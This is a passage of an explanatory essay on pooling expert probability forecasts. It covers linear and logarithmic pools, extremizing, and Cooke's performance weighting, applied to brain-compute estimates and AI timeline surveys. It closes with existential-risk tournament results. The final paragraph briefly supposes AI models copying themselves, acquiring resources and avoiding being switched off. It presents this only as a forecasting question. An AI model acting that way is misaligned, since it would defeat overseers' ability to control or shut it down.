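Here Q₁(q) is one expert's q quantile. If one expert's median year is 2035 and another's is 2075, quantile averaging gives a pooled median of 2055. On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, the linear pool averages the experts' curves vertically, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

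### Two experts on the brain's computing power

Suppose two experts estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks. The low expert's distribution is a bell curve centred on 10¹⁴, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so it gives about a 68% chance that the answer is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. The high expert's distribution has the same width but is centred on 10¹⁸.

| | Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | More than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
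|---|---|---|
| Low expert | 16% | 0.003% |
| High expert | 16% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 16% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 68% | 2% |

The linear pool keeps both bell curves at half their height. The logarithmic pool replaces them with a single bell curve centred on 10¹⁶, again with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Since 10¹⁸ is two standard deviations above the centre, the chance of a higher value is only about 2%.

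The right pool depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose the low expert thinks that counting spikes is enough, while the high expert thinks that a model must include the processing in dendrites. If one of these theories is right and we can't tell which, there is a 50% chance that the high expert is right, and in that case a 50% chance that the answer is above 10¹⁸. Multiplying these chances gives 25%, as in the linear pool. The logarithmic pool is badly wrong here because it gives a 68% chance to a range that has only a 16% chance under either theory.

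Now suppose that the experts share a theory and have seen the same evidence, but one tends to estimate too low and the other too high. The truth is then more likely to lie between their estimates, so the logarithmic pool makes sense. If they had made separate measurements with independent errors, the pooled curve should be even narrower, and the chance of exceeding 10¹⁸ would be about 0.2%.

The size of the disagreement counts against these last two readings. Two unbiased estimates with independent errors this small would differ by at least four orders of magnitude about once in 200 cases, so at least one of the experts is probably overconfident or using the wrong theory. If we double both standard deviations to allow for overconfidence, the logarithmic pool gives a 16% chance of exceeding 10¹⁸ and the linear pool gives 26%. Most of the original gap between the two formulas came from treating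 the experts' narrow ranges as accurate.

The linear pool is the safer choice for estimates of the brain's computing power, because Carlsmith's interviewees disagreed about which biological details matter, and they can't all be right.

Quantile averaging gives the same result as the logarithmic pool in this example only because both experts are equally confident. If the high expert's standard deviation were three orders of magnitude, quantile averaging would still give a centre of 10¹⁶. The centre of the logarithmic pool would fall to about 10¹⁴·⁴, close to the more confident expert's estimate, which is an improvement only if that expert's confidence reflects knowledge.

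Quantile averaging also depends on the scale. Averaging the exponents 14 and 18 gives 10¹⁶, but averaging 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ directly gives 5 × 10¹⁷, to which the low estimate contributes almost nothing. The other formulas give the same answer on either scale.

### Answers of 10% and 75%

Suppose one expert gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 75%. The linear pool is 42.5%. To get the geometric mean of odds, we convert the answers to odds of 1/9 and 3, multiply them to get 1/3, and take the square root, which is 0.577. Converting these odds back to a probability gives about 37%.

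Neither expert believes either figure. Neuroscientists' answers about preserved memories had peaks near these same two values, so this isn't an unusual case.

The median is unstable when people are split into two camps of nearly equal size. If 51 people say 10% and 50 people say 75%, the median is 10%. If one person switches from 10% to 75%, the median jumps to 75%, while the linear pool moves by less than one percentage point.

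The geometric mean is lower than the average here because, in terms of odds, 10% is further from 50% than 75% is. The two methods differ more when the probabilities are extreme. In Adamczewski's example, two experts say 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

The logarithmic pool is sensitive to very low probabilities, which is useful if an expert who says 0.1% knows something the others don't, but harmful if that expert is careless or overconfident. If any expert says 0%, the combined probability is zero, whatever the others think.

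The choice of formula also depends on how we penalise mistakes. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden match each pooling formula to a rule for scoring forecasts. Suppose the penalty is the square of the forecast's distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if AI arrives by 2040 and 0 if it doesn't. Picking one of our two experts at random gives an average penalty of 0.436 if AI arrives and 0.286 if it doesn't. Forecasting their average, 42.5%, cuts the penalty by 0.106 in either case, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. If the penalty is instead minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the largest guaranteed improvement comes from the geometric mean of odds, 37%. The logarithmic penalty is much larger when someone gives a tiny probability to something that then happens, so it suits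 people who think the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters.

### What each formula preserves and gives up

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) compare pools by which reasonable requirements each one meets. One requirement is that if all the experts give the same probabilities, the pool must give those probabilities too. Another is that the pooled probability of an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only the linear pool meets both requirements.

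The logarithmic pool fails the requirement about single events. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that the brain's tasks take less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 80% that they take between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, and 10% that they take more. Another expert's probabilities for the same ranges are 80%, 10% and 10%. Both experts give a 10% chance of more than 10¹⁷, but the logarithmic pool gives 15%. If the organisers merge the two lower ranges before pooling, the pool gives 10%. The organisers could therefore change the result by dividing the possibilities more or less finely.

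The linear pool avoids this, but each expert must keep the same weight across the whole distribution. If organisers gave a neuroscientist more weight for one range and a programmer more for another, the pooled probabilities might not add up to 100%. This is another reason to ask about the biology and the conversion into FLOP/s separately.

With the linear pool, the result depends on whether we average the experts' answers before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the experts who gave AI a 10% and a 75% chance see a result that is three times as likely if AI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. Each expert should multiply their odds by three, which raises the probabilities to 25% and 90%. The average of these is 57.5%, but if we average the original answers first and then multiply the odds by three, we get 69%. The logarithmic pool gives 63% either way. In *A Characterization Theorem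 for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest proved that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only pool with this property. Dietrich and List think those conditions aren't compelling in themselves.

News is also evidence about how much to trust each expert, which makes this failure less damaging than it looks. Suppose the result had a 60% chance of appearing if AI will arrive by 2040 and a 20% chance otherwise. The expert at 75% should have given it a 50% chance of appearing, and the expert at 10% should have given it 24%. If we scale the experts' weights in proportion to those chances, averaging their updated answers also gives 69%. The linear pool is therefore consistent if we treat each expert as a theory that might be true and adjust our trust in it as evidence comes in, but not if we keep the weights fixed.

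No formula for combining experts' distributions can be consistent both when organisers merge ranges and when new evidence arrives. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) takes this result from the statistician Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues. It also reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, objected to judging pools by these consistency tests, arguing that a pooled distribution isn't any single person's belief and so needn't behave like one. That defence is fair if the pool is only a summary of expert opinion, as Clemen and Winkler describe it. It doesn't help a forecaster who updates the pool on new evidence or puts it into a model, because that forecaster is using it as a belief.

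Pools can also create links between events that every expert considers unrelated. Suppose AI needs both cheaper hardware and better software, and two experts agree that these advances are independent. The pessimist gives each a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, which makes the chance of both 1%. The optimist gives each 90%, which makes the chance of both 81%. The linear pool gives each a 50% chance but gives both together 41%, rather than the 25% that independence would imply.

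Richard Pettigrew lists this failure to preserve independence among the objections to linear pooling in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017). The logarithmic pool gives 25% here, but Dietrich and List note that it doesn't always preserve independence either. The linear pool's 41% seems reasonable if we don't know which expert to believe, because the hardware's arrival would give us reason to trust the optimist more, and so to expect the software too.

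Quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool but a narrower distribution. In the brain example, the linear pool's standard deviation is about 2.2 orders of magnitude, compared with 1 for the quantile average. Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They reported in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) that averaging quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

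Evidence from other fields suggests the opposite. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reanalyses 49 studies of expert judgement, and in 28 of them a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the quantile average as inaccurate. Professional economists work from much the same data, and their theories rarely differ as much as the low and high experts' theories of the brain. A narrow pooled estimate is riskier when the experts disagree about which theory is right.

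### Experts who share assumptions

Pooling works partly because one person's errors cancel out another's. A mistake that everyone makes stays in the pooled answer, however many people take part.

We can measure the loss with the correlation between experts' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose n equally good experts make unbiased estimates, each with an error variance of s², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is:

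s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With a correlation of 0.5, thirty experts are worth 30 / 15.5, or about two, independent experts. Inviting more people hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. All 1,714 people who answered the question about HLMI would also be worth about two. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would make thirty experts worth nearly eight, so it's usually better to find people with different methods than to find more people.

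We can't calculate the correlation for AI forecasts until the outcomes are known, but it's unlikely to be small, because AI researchers read the same papers and use the same systems. Their combined date for HLMI moved by 13 years in the 14 months in which ChatGPT appeared. Estimates of the brain's computing power also share methods. For example, Freitas and Bostrom both counted spikes through synapses. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Robert Winkler developed a model for pooling related forecasts and found that the result is quite sensitive to how strongly the forecasts depend on each other.

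AI Impacts' graphs include a 95% confidence interval around the average curve, which is narrow because so many people answered. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. It doesn't account for a mistake that most AI researchers share or show the range of their opinions. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

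### Making the pooled answer more extreme

If experts have independent evidence, their pooled probability should sometimes be more extreme than any of their answers. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises their probability to 70%, or odds of 2.33. Someone who had all three pieces should multiply the starting odds of 1 by 2.33 three times, which gives odds of 12.7, or 93%. The average, the median and the geometric mean of odds would all give 70%.

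Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

In this example the right power is 3, the number of experts. If all three had seen the same evidence, the right power would be 1 and the answer should stay at 70%. Dietrich and List make the same distinction, and recommend the logarithmic pool when experts share all their information. When each expert has private information, Dietrich and List instead multiply the probabilities and correct for what the experts believed at the start.

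Most groups are somewhere in between. If the experts started at 50% and the strength of their evidence follows bell curves, the right power turns out to be m, the number of independent experts that the group is worth. This is the result for thirty experts whose pooled answer is 70%:

| Correlation between experts | Right power | Extremized answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 98% |
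| 0.5 | 1.9 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

A forecaster who assumes a correlation of 0.2 when it is really 0.8 will report 98% instead of 74%, which is much worse than leaving the answer at 70%.

Extremizing has worked well on questions about current affairs. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods on forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and an extremized geometric mean of odds did best. Many questions in such tournaments are resolved within months, so researchers can measure how underconfident a group's forecasts are and choose a power to match. That power may stop working if the forecasters improve, and extremizing is unsuitable for groups that are already overconfident.

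Forecasts of human-level AI don't have those past answers, and there's no reason to think experts started at 50%. Suppose two experts each put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 10%, and separate evidence then raised each estimate to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 3.86, so the two together raise the probability from 10% to 62%. Extremizing the 30% with a power of 2 would instead lower it to 16%, because 30% is below 50%. A forecaster who doesn't know where the experts began can therefore correct their estimate in the wrong direction.

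In principle, a forecaster could treat the experts' answers as data instead of choosing a formula to combine them. The forecaster would start with their own probability that AI arrives by a given date, then update it according to how likely each set of answers would be if it did. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* reviews this approach, which statisticians call supra-Bayesian. It can account for correlation between the experts' answers, but somebody has to supply all the likelihoods, and Dietrich and List doubt that a group could agree on them.

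### How AI Impacts gets from answers to 2047

AI Impacts starts with each respondent's three points, such as a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.

The organisers then fit a curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every other year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and have two adjustable numbers, shape and scale. For the example above, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years. That's close to the person's answers, but respondents never see their curves, so they can't correct a bad fit.

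AI Impacts then averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, which is a linear pool with equal weights. If there were only three respondents and their curves gave HLMI a 95%, 45% and 10% chance of arriving by 2047, the average for that year would be 50%.

Finally, the organisers find the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. For HLMI, that year is 2047. The same steps give 2116 for FAOL. Nobody answered a question about 2047, and the typical respondent may not think HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by then. In the example with three respondents, two give it less than a 50% chance by that year.

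### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski tested these steps by replacing them one at a time.

He found clear problems with the gamma curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two points but usually not three. The organisers chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which treats a change from 90% to nearly 100% as minor. As a result, some curves match two of a person's points and miss the third by a wide margin. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, with odds 777 times as high. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

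He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This barely changed the pooled forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. He also tried other standard families of curves, which made little difference. The exact method behind the flexible curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that other people can check the results.

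Changing the pooling formula mattered more, though several formulas wouldn't work on these data. The geometric mean of odds fails because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come too close to those values for a computer to distinguish. He tried replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones, but the result depended heavily on where he set the limits. With limits at roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds came out close to the ordinary average. The ordinary average therefore behaves almost as if nobody had given a probability below 10% or above 90%, even though the survey asked half its respondents for their 10% and 90% years.

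Averaging the years also fails, because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years, and a few such answers can determine the mean. Among respondents who gave years for full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

That left him with the median. He thought that the median of the probabilities for each year probably always gives the same curve as the median of the years for each probability, but he hadn't tried to prove it or look for a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the two are equivalent under certain conditions. It also finds that the median is better calibrated than the average when experts are independent and well calibrated, but these are strong assumptions for AI forecasts.

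In Adamczewski's comparisons, the median curve starts below the average curve and later rises above it. This is because a minority of respondents give high chances of early arrival, which pull up the average but not the median, and a minority give low chances of arrival even centuries from now, which pull the average down in later years. If a quarter of respondents gave FAOL no chance before 2500, the average for that year couldn't exceed 75%, even if everyone else was certain it would have arrived. Similar answers explain why the average curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

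Finally, he merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. The table compares his result with the original results.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
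| Both merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the two questions accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski kept them separate, his methods gave even-odds dates very similar to the original ones. The median matters more for the early and late dates, because it has brought the 20% and 80% dates closer together. This makes the forecast look more certain even though the respondents disagree as much as before.

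He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result in both directions. The average is better for anyone planning for an early arrival, because a government shouldn't ignore a large minority that expects one. If 40% of respondents were certain that AI would arrive within ten years and the other 60% gave it no chance, the median would be zero and the average would be 40%.

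He is much more confident that AI Impacts should show how far apart the answers are. In his merged analysis, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance of being feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. If there's room for only one sentence, he suggests reporting that the experts think full automation is unlikely to be feasible by 2048 (20%) but probably will be by 2103 (80%).

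## Discussion, testing and weighting of experts

A pooling formula combines the experts' answers as they are. Organisers can also have the experts share evidence and answer again, or test them on questions with known answers and use the results to set their weights. Both methods take much more work than a survey. For example, participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity argued for four months.

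### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without a meeting, where people tend to defer to whoever is most senior or talks most. Each expert privately answers a questionnaire. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with anonymous reasons for the unusual ones, and the experts answer again. This continues until the answers stop changing much, and the coordinator usually reports the median of the last round.

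Answers in a Delphi study tend to move closer together, but it's hard to tell why. An expert who moves their date for human-level AI from 2090 to 2050 after seeing the group's median of 2045 may have learned something from the other experts' reasons, or may just not want to disagree with the group.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts share information, talk openly and agree on one distribution with the help of a facilitator (Gosling 2018, *SHELF*). They first go over the evidence, and then each privately writes down a distribution. One way to do this is the roulette method, in which an expert places counters in boxes that stand for ranges of values, so three counters out of 20 in one box mean a 15% probability for that range. The facilitator shows everyone the results, and the experts explain why their distributions differ.

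The facilitator then asks the group what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing all this. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) defines the group's answer as what this observer would believe. An expert can agree to that answer without giving up their own view. The facilitator fits a curve to it and shows the group what the curve implies, so the experts can correct a bad fit, which AI Impacts' respondents couldn't do.

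Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, who developed SHELF, write on its website that an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent session. That seems optimistic for a group with two entrenched camps. If the camps hold different theories of the brain, an impartial observer's probability distribution should have two peaks, and the facilitator would have to stop the group from settling on a polite compromise between them.

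The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps the discussion but drops the consensus:

1. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in the range.
2. The experts see each other's estimates under code names and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and clear up different readings of the question.
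3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates by formula.

According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the scores stay anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure doesn't distort people's judgements. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* describes an IDEA exercise on AI, national security and human enhancement whose 33 participants came from fields including neuroscience and computer science. A panel on the brain's computing power would need experts from both of those fields, although this group scored emerging issues instead of estimating a quantity.

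### Whether discussion makes experts more accurate

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, collected estimates before and after discussion, and compared them with measurements that became available later.

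Of the 58 people who took part in both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. The groups' median error score fell from 0.031 to 0.027, about an eighth. Their ranges, which should have contained the truth 80% of the time, did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after. Averaging reduced error more than discussion did, since the median group's error score was already about a quarter lower than the median individual's before any discussion.

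Hemming and colleagues attribute very large improvements mostly to clearing up ambiguous wording. Two participants, for example, improved their starfish estimates by more than 20 per two-minute survey, when 0.22 is enough to signal the start of an outbreak. This is encouraging for AI surveys, where people may read "every task" and "every occupation" differently. But all the groups held a discussion, so the study can't show how much people would have improved by reviewing their answers without one.

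Discussion can also make a pooled answer less accurate even when it makes every expert more accurate. Suppose thirty experts' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. The formula for experts who share assumptions then gives their average an error variance of 0.23. If discussion halves each expert's variance but raises the correlation to 0.6, because they all rely on the same arguments, the variance of the average rises to 0.31. Organisers should therefore keep the answers from before the discussion, so they can see whether a narrower spread reflects new evidence or only imitation.

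Hemming and colleagues also found no significant relationship between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise, and the most accurate participants weren't among those their peers had recommended. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* similarly reports evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. If reputation and confidence are poor guides to accuracy, it makes sense to test experts instead.

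### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts by their performance. The experts answer the organisers' questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The organisers score the seed answers and use the scores to weight each expert's distributions in a linear pool. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as a key support for decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

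The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall below the 5% quantile on 5% of questions, between the 5% and 50% quantiles on 45%, between the 50% and 95% quantiles on 45%, and above the 95% quantile on 5%. The calibration score measures how well the results fit those shares. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the underlying statistic:

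T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

N is the number of seed questions, p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, and s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares. An empty bin adds zero to T. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of T at least this high by chance. The organisers look up this probability in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

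Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions. The truth falls below the expert's range four times, above it four times, and in each of the two middle bins six times. The actual shares are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, so:

T = 40 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] = 40 × [0.555 − 0.243] = 12.45

The calibration score is about 0.006. Only about six in a thousand well-calibrated experts would do this badly by chance. The score changes quickly with a few more or fewer misses:

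| Below the range | Lower middle bin | Upper middle bin | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

An expert whose 90% ranges contain all 20 correct answers scores only 0.24, because that result suggests the ranges are too wide.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains the true answer and all the experts' quantiles, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then compare the expert's distribution with an even spread over that interval:

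I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the interval that the expert's bins take up. If the interval runs from 0 to 10, an expert who gives quantiles of 4, 5 and 6 scores 1.15 and one who gives quantiles of 2, 5 and 8 scores 0.23. The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the narrow expert has a calibration score of 0.006 and the wide expert has two misses at each end, their products are 0.007 and 0.14. Scaling these to sum to 1 gives the wide expert 95% of the weight, even though the narrow expert is five times as informative. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does because it can vary by several orders of magnitude, while information rarely does.

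The organisers also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. They score the pooled answer from each possible cut-off on the seed questions, as if it came from another expert, and choose the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information.

### Performance weights against equal weights

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. In 32 of them, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally on the seed questions. This is weak evidence, because the organisers used the same questions to set the weights.

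A better test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the pooled answer on the rest. When Colson and Cooke did this with every possible subset containing 80% of the seed questions in each study, performance weights outscored equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result like that would be about 0.001. The average advantage was smaller on the held-out questions, where performance weights had 1.44 times the combined score (calibration times information) of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times on the full set of seed questions.

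On the held-out questions, the pooled answers with performance weights got about 75% of the calibration score that equal weights got. They still scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative, and 0.75 × 2 is 1.5, close to the measured ratio. This is a good reason to use performance weights if the main goal is narrower ranges, but a weaker one for AI timelines, where overconfidence may be the bigger danger.

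Cooke's method also uses the combined score to choose its weights, so judging the method by that score may favour it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* raised this objection to earlier comparisons by Cooke and Louis Goossens. But performance weights also do better on a different measure. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues compared medians on held-out questions, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74% of the time. They made 75 million comparisons, but these reused the same few dozen studies, so the evidence is much weaker than if the comparisons had been independent.

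Other researchers have found equal weights hard to beat. When Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, performance weights did better than equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the analysis to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads, and it lands heads and tails equally often. If we weight the experts by how likely they thought the results were, they get equal weights and their average is 50%. If we leave out one tails, the remaining results have one more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The weighted average then gives heads a 68% chance and the missing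 tails only 32%. The reverse happens if we leave out a heads. This is a good reply to Clemen's result, and a milder version of the bias probably worked against performance weights in Colson and Cooke's own test.

The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined don't settle whether to use performance weights in any given study. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set them. Performance weighting did better when the best expert on the panel was well calibrated, which can't be counted on. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also notes Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are uncertain,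 a problem that equal weights avoid.

Another problem, which Calleo found, is that the calibration score assumes an expert's misses on different seed questions are unrelated, when they often share a cause. If all 20 questions are about economic growth in different countries, one global recession could make a well-calibrated expert miss many of them. Calleo estimates that in each of three social science studies, the 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the worked example were worth only 12, the calibration score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.06, which would raise the expert's weight roughly tenfold.

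### Seed questions for the brain's computing power

Nobody knows how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks, so this can't be a seed question. Organisers would have to ask about related facts that experts can't look up. For the biology, they could ask for the average firing rate in a recording that a laboratory hasn't published yet, or the number of synapses in a piece of cortex that someone is still mapping. For the conversion into FLOP/s, they could ask how long a new brain simulation will take on a given machine, or how small a neural network can be and still predict a particular cell's output.

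The argument for seed questions is that an expert's overconfidence may carry over from one question to another. If a neuroscientist's 90% ranges for firing rates contain the true value only half the time, their ranges for the brain's total computing power are probably too narrow as well. Scores on seed questions also seem to reflect expertise. Cooke and Goossens gave technical questions to teachers at a training institution and to their students, and the teachers scored significantly better on both calibration and information.

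The case against weighting experts by their test scores is that the biggest disagreements about the brain are about which details matter. An expert can know every firing rate and still be wrong about whether a model needs to include the processing in dendrites. Colson and Cooke tested whether experts' performance on some seed questions predicted their performance on others. All of those questions had answers that somebody could check, so the tests can't show that the skill carries over to a question like the one about dendrites.

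Weighting experts by their test scores could do damage here. With equal weights, the linear pool of the low and high experts' estimates, centred on 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, gave a 25% chance that the answer is above 10¹⁸. Suppose both experts are then tested on 20 questions about firing rates, and the low expert gets a calibration score of 0.62 and the high expert 0.10, with equal information scores. The low expert now has 86% of the weight, and the chance that the answer is above 10¹⁸ falls to about 7%. The high expert's theory of dendrites has lost most of its influence because of two extra misses on questions unrelated to dendrites.

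Seed questions are more useful for the separate parts of the calculation than for the choice between theories. Organisers could use the scores to weight neuroscientists when combining estimates of spikes per second, and programmers when combining estimates of FLOP per spike. For the choice between theories, they should weight the experts equally, or use the scores only to warn those whose ranges are too narrow and let them answer again. They should also draw the questions from different laboratories and methods. By Calleo's formula, if the experts' misses on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, a thousand questions provide less information than 15 independent ones.

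### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion brings forecasters closer together on long-range questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. The institute's research director describes its four stages in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they saw another team's forecasts and could revise their own.

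Forecasting tournaments normally pay people for accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored soon enough to reward the people who made them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments suit these questions badly. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written explanations, and participants wrote more than five million words.

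Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, this was true even of the most active participants.

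The tournament was an imperfect test of persuasion. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant wrote that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for persuasion.

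Reciprocal scoring rewards knowing what other people think, even if they are wrong. The five AI experts who scored best gave a median chance of extinction of 0.24%, far below the 3% for all AI experts. Better forecasters may be less worried, but five people is a tiny sample, and part of the score depended on predicting the answers of superforecasters, who were less worried than the AI experts.

### Why the disagreement lasted

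If people disagree because they know different things, sharing what they know should bring their views closer. Four months should have been long enough for everyone who stayed to hear the main arguments about AI, so much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how people weigh the same evidence.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with two smaller groups, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. It reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The sceptics gave about a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the concerned group gave about 25%. Karger told Rodriguez that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly understood each other's arguments by the end, but their views hardly converged. This makes poor engagement a much less likely explanation for the disagreement.

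The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together. Learning the answer to the best question it found would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. For example, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they gave that only a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their minds.

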